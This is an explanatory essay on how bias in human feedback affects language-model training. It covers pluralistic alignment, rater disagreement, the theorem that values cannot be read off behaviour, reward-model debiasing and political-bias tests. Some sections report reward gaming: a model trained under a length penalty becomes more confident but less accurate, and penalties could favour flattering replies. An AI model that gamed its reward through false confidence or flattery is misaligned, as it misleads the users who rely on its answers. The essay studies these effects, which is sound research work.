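Suppose neither answer in the 100-prompt example contains an error, and people differ only in taste. Seventy percent always prefer the long answer, and 30 percent always prefer the short one. A model that always gives the long answer agrees with the majority every time, but its answers don't reflect what the other 30 percent want.

There are several ways to represent those people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model *distributionally* pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, here 70 and 30 percent of the time. A *steerable* model can adopt a particular perspective, such as that of a user who likes short answers. An *Overton* pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public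 finds acceptable at a given time.)

Distributional pluralism suits a model that stands in for a population, such as one used to try out survey questions, but it suits individual users less well. If 70 percent of users prefer a long answer and 30 percent a short one, a model that matches this split by picking at random gives users the answer they prefer 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Always giving the long answer would satisfy 70 percent of users, and a steerable model that knew each user's taste could satisfy everyone.

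How badly a model misses the spread also depends on the measure. If we check only whether its most frequent answer is the majority's, a model that gives the long answer 70, 97 or 100 percent of the time gets full marks. Plank recommends comparing whole distributions, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two answers is

D = 0.7 × ln(0.7 / m) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / (1 − m))

where m is the share of the time that the model gives the long answer. D is 0 when m is 70 percent, 0.46 when it is 97 percent, and infinite when it is 100 percent. A simple difference in percentage points would be 0, 27 and 30. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides how much worse it is to leave out a view entirely than to give it 3 percent of the time.

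### Biased samples and biased summaries

When the spread of judgments is the reference, the choice of annotators can introduce bias. Suppose a population has equal numbers of younger and older people. The younger people choose the long answer 90 percent of the time and the older people 50 percent, which makes 70 percent overall. If 80 percent of the annotators are younger, the panel will choose it 82 percent of the time, a bias of 12 points. Weighting each group by its share of the population removes this bias, provided that the researcher knows age matters and the older annotators resemble older people in general.

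Summarising the choices can also introduce bias. Even with a perfectly representative sample, a reward model that ignores who made each choice will score the long answer about 0.85 higher, which corresponds to 70 percent in the Bradley–Terry formula. The right difference would be about 2.2 for the younger group and 0 for the older one, which has no preference for length.

A pluralistic reward model instead lets the score depend on the user or group as well as the answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that adapt to a person or group using a little information about them. For Overton pluralism, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to teach a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier method combined the outputs of separate models for different communities.

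Personal reward models need a lot of data from each person. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM dataset for experiments in personalised training because few others are suitable. PRISM has only about 18 rated exchanges per participant. If each exchange were a choice between a long and a short answer, an estimate of how often someone prefers the long one would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Developers can reduce this noise by using data from similar people, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad attributes risks stereotyping the people who have them.

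### How the population changes the verdict

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured how ratings of harm differ between demographic groups. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated the harmfulness of about 50 AI-generated images, together with their prompts, on a five-point scale. When one Black and one White rater were compared, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher score for personal harm was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability for women compared with men was 0.55.

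If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, 0.57 would mean that the two groups' averages were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. An image that half of the White raters found harmful would then seem harmful to about 60 percent of the Black raters. A model that predicted a 50 percent chance of "harmful" for that image would be unbiased relative to the White raters, about 10 points too lenient relative to the Black raters, and about 5 points too lenient relative to a pool with equal numbers of both.

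Black and White raters differed less (0.53) when asked how harmful *other people* would find an image, as did women and men (0.52). The spread therefore depends on whether raters report their own reaction or predict someone else's. Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which trained safety raters had been split, so the spread for ordinary images is probably narrower.

People within a group also differed a great deal. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, one of the highest ratios in the study. But agreement across all raters was only 0.24, so even this group's internal agreement was probably around 0.33. For East Asian and Latinx raters as a whole, the ratio was about 1, so knowing a rater's ethnicity helped little in predicting whom they would agree with. A model steered to "the Latinx view" would follow an average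 that many Latinx people don't share.

The equal groups make comparisons easy, but they don't match any country's population. PRISM, by contrast, includes samples matched to census data for the UK and the US, the only two countries for which this was possible. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that including them "biases PRISM as a whole" towards two Western nations. The British sample can be roughly unbiased as a sample of Britain while making the dataset more biased as a sample of the world. All 1,500 participants also spoke English and worked through the same online platform.

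### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

A distribution of labels can mislead even if it comes from the right population, because raters usually have to choose one label each. Someone who thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both defensible must still pick one, just as annotators on Anthropic's eight-point scale had to favour one of two equally good answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one label is defensible, and proposes asking for a *response set*, in which each rater marks every label they consider reasonable.

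Suppose 100 people must each choose one label for a reply, and 30 choose "toxic" while 70 choose "not toxic". If none of the 70 think "toxic" is also reasonable, 30 percent of people accept that label. If 21 of the 70 do, 51 percent accept it. The choices are the same in both cases, so asking more people to choose one label won't distinguish them.

This can change which LLM judge looks best. In an invented example, two judges rate the same reply many times:

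| | Choose "toxic" when forced to pick one | Mark "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 51% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% |
| Judge B | 10% | 51% |

Judge A matches people perfectly on forced choices, so it is chosen under the usual test. But if the developer wants to block any reply that more than half of people could reasonably call toxic, only judge B makes the right decision. Judge B counts the same labels as reasonable that people do, but in doubtful cases it picks a different one when it has to choose.

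In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected by the paper's method. In an example published with the paper's code, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth in the standard test.

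The 31 percent figure is a maximum, and the human side of the experiment was partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues calculated how the judges would compare under various assumptions about which other labels those people would have accepted. The results are strong evidence that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but they don't establish how often this happens in practice. Developers can get a reasonable estimate for their own task from about 100 items with both kinds of rating.

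The developer must also choose a threshold when using response sets. If 20 percent of people think "toxic" is a reasonable label for a reply, a threshold of 10 percent blocks the reply, but a threshold of 50 percent lets it through. A low threshold lets a small minority block a reply that most people consider harmless.

### When the spread contains mistakes

The main objection is that some disagreement is error, and a model that matches the spread will reproduce it. If two thirds of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a model that gives that answer two thirds of the time matches the population exactly. Sorensen and colleagues guard against this by separating correct answers from merely reasonable ones. But they count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The second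 condition would count a mistake as correct if nearly everyone made it.

Random slips in individual choices also bias the measured spread of judgments, because they pull it towards an even split. Adding more raters doesn't remove this bias, although slips do tend to cancel out when we want only the majority's choice. If 80 percent of people prefer the long answer but everyone picks the wrong button one time in six, the long answer gets 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 70 percent of the choices. This makes the minority look like 30 percent of people instead of 20.

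Asking the same people twice can reveal such slips. Three quite different populations would all choose the long answer 70 percent of the time:

| People who prefer the long answer | Chance of a slip | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 100% |
| 80% | 1 in 6 | 72% |
| 100% | 3 in 10 | 58% |

This works if slips are independent and preferences don't change between tests, although some people who switch answers may have had no real preference. Like any repeat test, it misses mistakes that people make consistently.

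Other checks catch different errors. Rastogi and colleagues let raters answer "unsure", invited written explanations, and used attention checks to exclude careless raters from the main results, which apparently removed about 9 percent of the ratings. An explanation can reveal that a rater misread a prompt, and adding missing context can show whether raters disagreed only because they imagined different situations.

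Researchers can also look for patterns in who disagrees. Basile and colleagues cite an experiment on hate speech in which grouping raters by their labels revealed social and demographic differences between the groups. Careless clicking would be unlikely to produce such groups, so a clear pattern is good evidence that the disagreement isn't just noise. It doesn't show that every group is right, because people can share false beliefs as well as values. The lack of a pattern doesn't prove that raters were careless either, since they may differ in a way that nobody recorded.

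No general test separates error from legitimate variation. Plank calls telling them apart an open challenge, and Basile and colleagues ask when it is possible at all. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which introduced more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, calls for more work on distinguishing sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) says the dataset treats differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. That is a sensible default when raters judge whether a remark is offensive, but not when they judge whether it is true. Many safety ratings, such as whether a reply contains harmful misinformation, involve both judgments.

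### Whose judgments to count

Even if we could remove every error, a complete record of people's preferences would not determine which single answer a model should give. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
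| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method starts from the two-way contests, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, so B comes first. RLHF on choices from different people also combines their preferences, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that it does so opaquely.

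A developer can avoid choosing a single answer by having the model present several, an approach called Overton pluralism. Someone must still decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, and a model that gives equal space to a well-supported view and a fringe one creates a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which again requires choosing a population in which to measure it.

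Conitzer and colleagues would start from the stakeholders, the people an AI system will affect, and then either sample them or let them elect representatives. For a general-purpose chatbot, the stakeholders could be most of humanity, including people who never use it and small children, who would need others to speak for them. Developers have mostly relied on whoever signs up for annotation platforms.

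Being a stakeholder doesn't determine how much a person's judgment should count, either. One of the prompts in Rastogi and colleagues' dataset is "muslim drinking", filed under religious bias. They balanced their raters by age, gender and ethnicity but not by religion, so very few of the people who rated the resulting image may have been Muslim. A sample matching the general public would give Muslims votes in proportion to their numbers, while a panel of the people depicted would give them every vote. The two panels could judge the image in opposite ways, and each would be unbiased relative to the population it was meant to represent.

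## Whether removing a bias requires a value judgment

To remove a bias from human feedback, a developer has to separate what annotators value from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of data about people's behaviour is enough to do this, so someone has to decide what people ought to value.

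They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, or a policy, π = p(R), and contains all the person's biases and limitations. To make inferring R as easy as possible, they suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

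They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Any behaviour is compatible with any values. An annotator who always picks the longer answer may like long answers and choose what they like, or may hate long answers and always choose what they like less. The second account sounds absurd, but both predict the same choices, so observing more choices can't rule it out.

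Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Other ambiguities disappear once we watch a person in enough different situations, but the ambiguity between a person's values and their biases remains, and it can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever an AI system does for someone whose reward function it doesn't know, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. They also see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

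### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists have a similar problem when infinitely many curves pass through the same data points, and they usually solve it by preferring the simplest curve. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this works for people's values. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Three explanations of any behaviour turn out to be very simple:

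- The person values nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational. Whatever they do has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person is perfectly irrational. Whatever they do has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

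Each explanation is only a few lines of code longer than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because anyone who has the explanation can work out the behaviour from it. In a talk, Armstrong notes that the simplest explanations tend to imply that humans are fully rational. If we accepted such an explanation, no annotator could be biased, since whatever they chose would be what they wanted most.

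We could exclude these three explanations by hand, but every sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. The opposite reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner treat each reward function as its negative, so the two changes cancel out. It is about as simple as the original explanation, but it implies that the person wants everything they avoid.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic steps like reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list take little code. How little is a matter of intuition, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. This seems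 a minor weakness, because ordinary programming languages would count as reasonable.

A more serious weakness is that two explanations can be "about as simple" without being equally probable. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the opposite explanation needs ten more bits than the sensible one, it is about a thousand times less probable. Simplicity could then favour the sensible explanation, but perhaps only because the programming language has a shorter command for finding the largest number than for finding the smallest, which would be a poor reason to conclude that people dislike pain.

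Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. One could reply that these details are already in the behaviour, and that the shortest program for generating human behaviour might work through goals and errors, just as the shortest description of the planets' paths uses gravity. The paper doesn't rule this out, but nobody has found such a program, and the theorem holds either way.

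### Assumptions that most people share

Armstrong and Mindermann consider their result "no reason for despair". We constantly infer what other people want, and often agree about it, so we must share some assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*, because we can't infer them from behaviour alone.

One of their examples is a poker player called Alice. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls rather than folding. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

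We could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls only when she is sure to win, most of us would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would still be assuming a great deal, for instance that she doesn't consistently do the opposite of what she wants. Examining her brain would help only if we knew how to interpret what we found.

Hardly anyone would object to some assumptions of this kind, such as the assumption that nobody wants an answer more because it appears on the left of the screen. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 78 percent of the time when it is on the left and 61 percent when it is on the right. In log-odds, this is a preference of about 0.85 for length and 0.4 for the left side. Varying the position separates the two effects, and the assumption justifies removing the 0.4 as a mistake. The assumption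 is still normative, but a developer who relies on it need not worry about imposing their own values.

However, the assumption about screen position doesn't help us decide what to do with the 0.85, and people's shared judgments are less reliable here. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Where judgments differ this much, a developer who relies on "what everyone knows is a mistake" is relying on only some people's view.

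Researchers rarely state which assumptions they are making. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, selected from those citing four influential works. Most of the 94 didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. This makes the strong normative assumption that people's choices reveal what they value, apart from some noise.

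### Is a preference for length a taste or a bias?

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 70 percent of the time. A simple model adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing the longer answer = difference in quality + γ

Since the answers are equally good, the difference in quality is 0, and γ = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

If the preference is a taste, a long answer is worth 0.85 more to the annotators, and their choices reflect this accurately. If it is a bias, a long answer is worth no more than a short one, and the annotators mistakenly add 0.85 when they judge it. Both accounts give a 70 percent probability of choosing the long answer in every pair, so they fit the data equally well however many pairs we collect. This is a small example of the theorem, since the 0.85 can be placed in either the reward function or the planner.

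The 0.85 for the length term comes from the data, but the developer has to decide whether to delete it, because the choice changes how the trained model behaves. In the 100-prompt example, training could turn the 70 percent preference into a model that gives the long answer 97 percent of the time. Deleting the length term would bring this down to 50 percent. A developer who thinks half of the preference is a genuine taste could keep 0.42, which corresponds to choosing the longer answer 60 percent of the time.

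Calling the answers "equally good" already requires a standard that ignores length. In real data, longer answers often contain more facts, so the length coefficient γ depends on what else the model includes. Suppose longer answers win 70 percent of all comparisons but only 55 percent of those between answers with the same facts. Then γ is 0.85 if we ignore content and 0.20 if we compare only answers with the same content. Subtracting 0.85 would penalise answers for the additional facts as well as the additional words.

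We could narrow the choice by showing annotators that the extra paragraphs repeat the first one and asking them again. But we can call their first answer a mistake only if we assume that their informed answer has more authority. Economists make the same assumption when they purify preferences.

### Who decides what is spurious?

Researchers have developed methods meant to find and remove the "spurious" part of a preference. Each method relies on a definition of "spurious", so whether using it requires a value judgment depends on where that definition comes from.

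Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that a text arises from hidden factors, some of them spurious. In the first version of their method, the developer names a feature to remove, such as length. Every hidden factor statistically related to this feature counts as spurious, and the rest count as "bias-free". Ng and colleagues prove that the bias-free factors can be recovered from data in which the named feature varies enough, and that a reward model trained on these factors won't respond to changes in that feature.

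The mathematics works equally well for any feature the developer names, including honesty. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the result as free of spurious information *relative to* the chosen feature. The definition can also remove too much. If longer answers in the data also tend to be more complete, completeness is related to length and so counts as spurious too. A reward model without that information might no longer penalize an answer for leaving out half of what the user asked for.

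Their second version compares several annotators, each of whom cares about some of the hidden factors, and keeps only the factors that all of them care about, so it needs no named feature. This works only if every annotator cares about every genuine factor and no spurious factor is common to them all. Ng and colleagues explain that such a shared spurious factor would be "indistinguishable from a true causal one".

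By this method, length counts as genuine if every annotator likes long answers, and cruelty counts as spurious if three in ten annotators object to cruel jokes and the rest don't mind them. The method would also fail on the seven raters of whom five followed tone and two checked facts, because neither tone nor correctness matters to all seven. It treats unanimity as the mark of a real value, whereas perspectivists would want to keep the minority's concerns, and neither view follows from the data.

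Another approach is to change one feature of an answer and hold the rest constant. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and the other in plain text. They then searched reward models for components that responded consistently to the formatting, and switched off ten of them. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on a set of difficult comparisons in which style favors the wrong answer.

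The experiment gives good evidence about which components respond to formatting, but it can't show whether a reward model *should* respond to it. Most cooks would find a recipe with numbered steps more useful than the same words in a single block of text. After Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to penalise lists, the models agreed less with people about lists.

Researchers can also ask a model to judge what is spurious. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an AI system explains why a reward model prefers one answer to another, and GPT-5.5 helps pick out the reasons that seem unrelated to "substantive response quality". The resulting list of six suspected faults includes wording that is more definite than the content justifies and precise statements of uncertainty added to seem credible.

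The example for the second fault concerns a model with an expected accuracy of about 70 percent, varying by about 2 points from run to run. The suspect answer is wrong to add "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, because the figure has no basis in the question. But "about 70 percent, give or take 2 points" also adds precise uncertainty, and it is a better answer than "around 70 percent". A reward model trained to penalize all such statements would penalize something that many people value in an adviser. To avoid this, someone has to distinguish honest uncertainty from uncertainty added for show, which requires a view of what a good answer is.

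### What happens when one bias is suppressed

Removing a feature can make the model worse even when everyone agrees that the feature is spurious. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model using a reward model with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one. The penalty subtracted points for every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. They repeated the training four times for each setting.

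| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so RLHF alone doesn't explain the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which training that can no longer raise the reward through one feature raises it through another. A likely reason in this case is that hedges add length, so a model that has to be brief drops them, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

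Neither accuracy on a multiple-choice test nor the model's tendency to give way when users disagreed with it changed by a statistically significant amount. The result comes from one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems. But it shows that a successful length correction can still come with a large loss of accuracy, which a developer who measured only length would not notice.

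Other features are correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and were judged by other users to be in the wrong. Controlling for model and prompt, replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Penalising length could therefore favour flattery, although it had no clear effect of this kind in the training experiment.

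A correction can also overshoot. One published method removes the overall relation between length and reward score. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it, the average correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher. The overall correlation did not show this because it mixed differences between prompts with differences between answers.

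Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction succeeded, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, test answers and therefore test results, but each starts training from a different language model. After training, one model has improved, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has exchanged one bias for another without improving, and the fourth has become worse. The test can't distinguish these cases because each trained model writes answers that differ from those in the test. Developers therefore have to examine what the model writes after training, including features they did not try to change. None of the 30 published works in their survey reported enough to certify that a correction had succeeded.

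Lamparth and colleagues' classification needs a list of spurious features as well as a measure of true quality. They acknowledge that anyone who targets a feature is declaring it spurious, whether or not the data could ever establish this. If we regarded confidence as a merit, the trained model in the table would be an example of overcorrection instead of substitution, because accuracy still fell. Our values can therefore change how we classify the failure without changing the 15-point drop in accuracy.

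### Political slant

Disagreement about the reference is most visible in politics. Fortune reports that Anthropic wants its models to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". To measure this, Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request asks why the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and the other asks why it weakens it. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score worse. Anthropic separately scores whether the model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses.

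This test uses symmetry as its reference, which has the advantage that nobody needs to know the correct view of healthcare to apply it. Anthropic doesn't present symmetry as the only possible reference. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses a written ideal instead. The company wrote answers illustrating the objectivity standards in its own published rules for model behaviour, and used them to develop a scoring guide. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists five faults in the guide: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing the model's own opinions, covering perspectives unevenly, and avoiding political questions unnecessarily. A model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily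 biased).

OpenAI, as quoted by MediaPost, found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on political bias than earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of answers to real users showed such bias. Even OpenAI's reference answers didn't score 0. Either they fall slightly short of the ideal, or the scoring guide counts some unavoidable features of a political answer as bias.

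The US government has a third standard. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the budget director, explains how agencies should apply the order when they buy language models, and sets out two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued guidance on applying the principles to its own purchases.

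The memo sets no test or passing score. Agencies must ask for general documents, such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with prompt pairs. A vendor could therefore submit a result based on symmetry or on a written ideal. The sentence about developers concerns their intentions, so an unplanned slant that a model picks up from its annotators might not violate it. Such a slant could still violate the broader requirement that models be neutral.

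The same model can count as unbiased under one of these references and biased under another. A model that enthusiastically agrees with every user, left or right, could do well on even-handedness because it treats the two sides equally, but it would score poorly under OpenAI's guide for amplifying users' views. Similarly, if one side of a debate relies on a false claim about crime figures, a model that corrects the claim treats the sides unequally, unlike one that writes equally persuasive essays for both, but it better satisfies the truth-seeking principle.

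Someone also has to choose the topics and decide what counts as the opposite view. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles. A position halfway between those parties on health insurance would be far from the center in many European countries.

Even graders with the same definition can apply it differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's usual grader, a Claude model, with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. Their scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This looks like an error if even-handedness means equal engagement with both requests, but it is correct if even-handedness means only that neither reply is hostile.

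### When error is a factual matter

The last example suggests a reply to the claim that removing a bias always requires a value judgment. Once we fix a goal, whether someone has made an error is a matter of fact, and people with very different values can agree on it. A chess move can be a blunder even though nobody has to want to win. In the same way, if the goal is accurate answers to trivia questions, an annotator who approves a wrong answer has made an error, and a correction that lowers accuracy from 56 to 41 percent has failed.

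The reply is right about goals that we can state without using the disputed judgments, such as producing code that runs or a quotation that appears in a passage. It is much weaker when the goal is a "helpful" or "neutral" answer. Two developers can both adopt the goal of helpfulness and disagree about whether a third paragraph helps. They haven't yet specified the goal precisely enough for the reply to apply, and they would have to make a value judgment to do so.

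Goals can also conflict. Suppose a length penalty shortens each answer by 34 tokens but lowers accuracy by one point instead of 15. Both effects are facts, but whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how much we care about brevity and accuracy.

Values matter even when the remaining question is factual, because we often have to act before we know the answer. Philosophers of science call the risk of acting on a wrong answer *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

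The same applies to length. Suppose the evidence suggests a probability m that annotators' preference for length is a mistake by their own standards. If we delete a genuine taste, users get answers that are too short for them. If we keep a mistake, they get padding. Deleting the preference has the lower expected cost when

m > cost of short answers / (cost of short answers + cost of padding)

If the two costs are equal, as they might be in casual conversation, we should delete the preference when m is above 50 percent. If answers that are too short do three times as much harm as answers that are too long, perhaps because they leave out warnings about a medicine, m has to be above 75 percent. When m is 60 percent, we should delete the preference in the first case and keep it in the second, although the evidence is the same.

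The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. A researcher can do this by publishing only the 60 percent, but the developer can't, because a reward model has to score long answers somehow, and leaving the preference in place is also a decision.

The word "bias" can make a value judgment look like the correction of an error. People usually mean the word as a criticism, so few will defend something a developer has called a bias. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values that corrections are supposed to uncover correspond to anything real, and whether a correction might remove valuable information. They also ask whether someone could abuse corrections to "intentionally remove inconvenient feedback".

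A developer needn't be acting in bad faith when it labels an inconvenient preference a bias. Long answers cost more to generate, so a company saves money if it decides that annotators' preference for them is a bias. Annotators who mark answers down for recommending the company's own products would be equally inconvenient, and a developer could call their preference "brand aversion" and subtract it by the same method, with statistics as sound as those for length.

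Even given the theorem, some corrections are less arbitrary than others. A correction for screen position relies on an assumption that almost everyone accepts, and one for factual errors relies on facts that others can check. The correction for brand aversion has neither. For length, the support depends on what the extra words contain and what users need. A developer should therefore state which normative assumption the correction relies on and keep the original choices, so that anyone who thinks the annotators wanted longer answers can restore the 0.85.

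## Where the reasoning becomes circular, and when that matters

A developer who corrects human feedback for length, tone or carelessness needs evidence that the correction worked. That evidence is often more human feedback, which may contain the same fault. The reasoning is then circular, because the developer uses judgments to support the correction and uses the correction to decide which judgments to trust. Some circular reasoning of this kind hides errors, but some is a normal part of learning to measure something.

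### Screening annotators by agreement

Some annotators don't try. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, a contractor who has worked on several companies' models describes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Developers therefore mix in check questions and drop people who get too many wrong. If nobody knows the right answers, developers can use the answers that earlier annotators agreed on.

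Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used crowdworkers' labels as the answer key for checking other annotators in a study of conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines. Fifteen crowdworkers labeled the themes in 19 quotations, and the researchers chose four check questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 had agreed. New annotators failed these checks 11.6 percent of the time. On each question, however, one or two of the original 15 (7 to 13 percent) had also given the "wrong" answer, so the new annotators may have been no more careless than the people who supplied the key.

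Schroeder and colleagues used agreement to test whether people had understood the basic task, which is reasonable. Using it to decide whose judgments count is more dangerous. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators judge answers by their tone and 30 check the facts. The answer key comes from a similar group, so it is based on tone wherever tone and facts conflict. If 90 percent of the tone-followers and 60 percent of the fact-checkers pass, 63 and 18 people remain, and the tone-followers' share rises from 70 to 78 percent. Screening the remaining annotators twice more at the same pass rates raises it to 84 and then 89 percent.

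Agreement rises too. If everyone sticks to their own rule, two randomly chosen annotators initially give the same verdict on 58 percent of the items where tone and facts conflict, and on 80 percent after three rounds. Anyone who treats agreement as a measure of quality will conclude that the screening worked.

In September 2025, LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" because it considered those votes arbitrary, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This reduces noise if those users vote at random. But it could also remove votes from someone who always picks the correct answer when most voters pick the longer one, because that pattern is unusual too. The changelog doesn't define "anomalous", so outsiders can't tell whether the filter removes such votes.

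### Testing a length correction on votes that favor length

AlpacaEval is an older benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate. The benchmark originally did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because people had similar preferences in the data its creators analyzed. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

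Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this by fitting the judge's choices with a formula:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the difference in general strength between the two models. The length term depends on the difference in length, with diminishing returns, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. For one version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, this raised the win rate from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and its ranking by 20 places.

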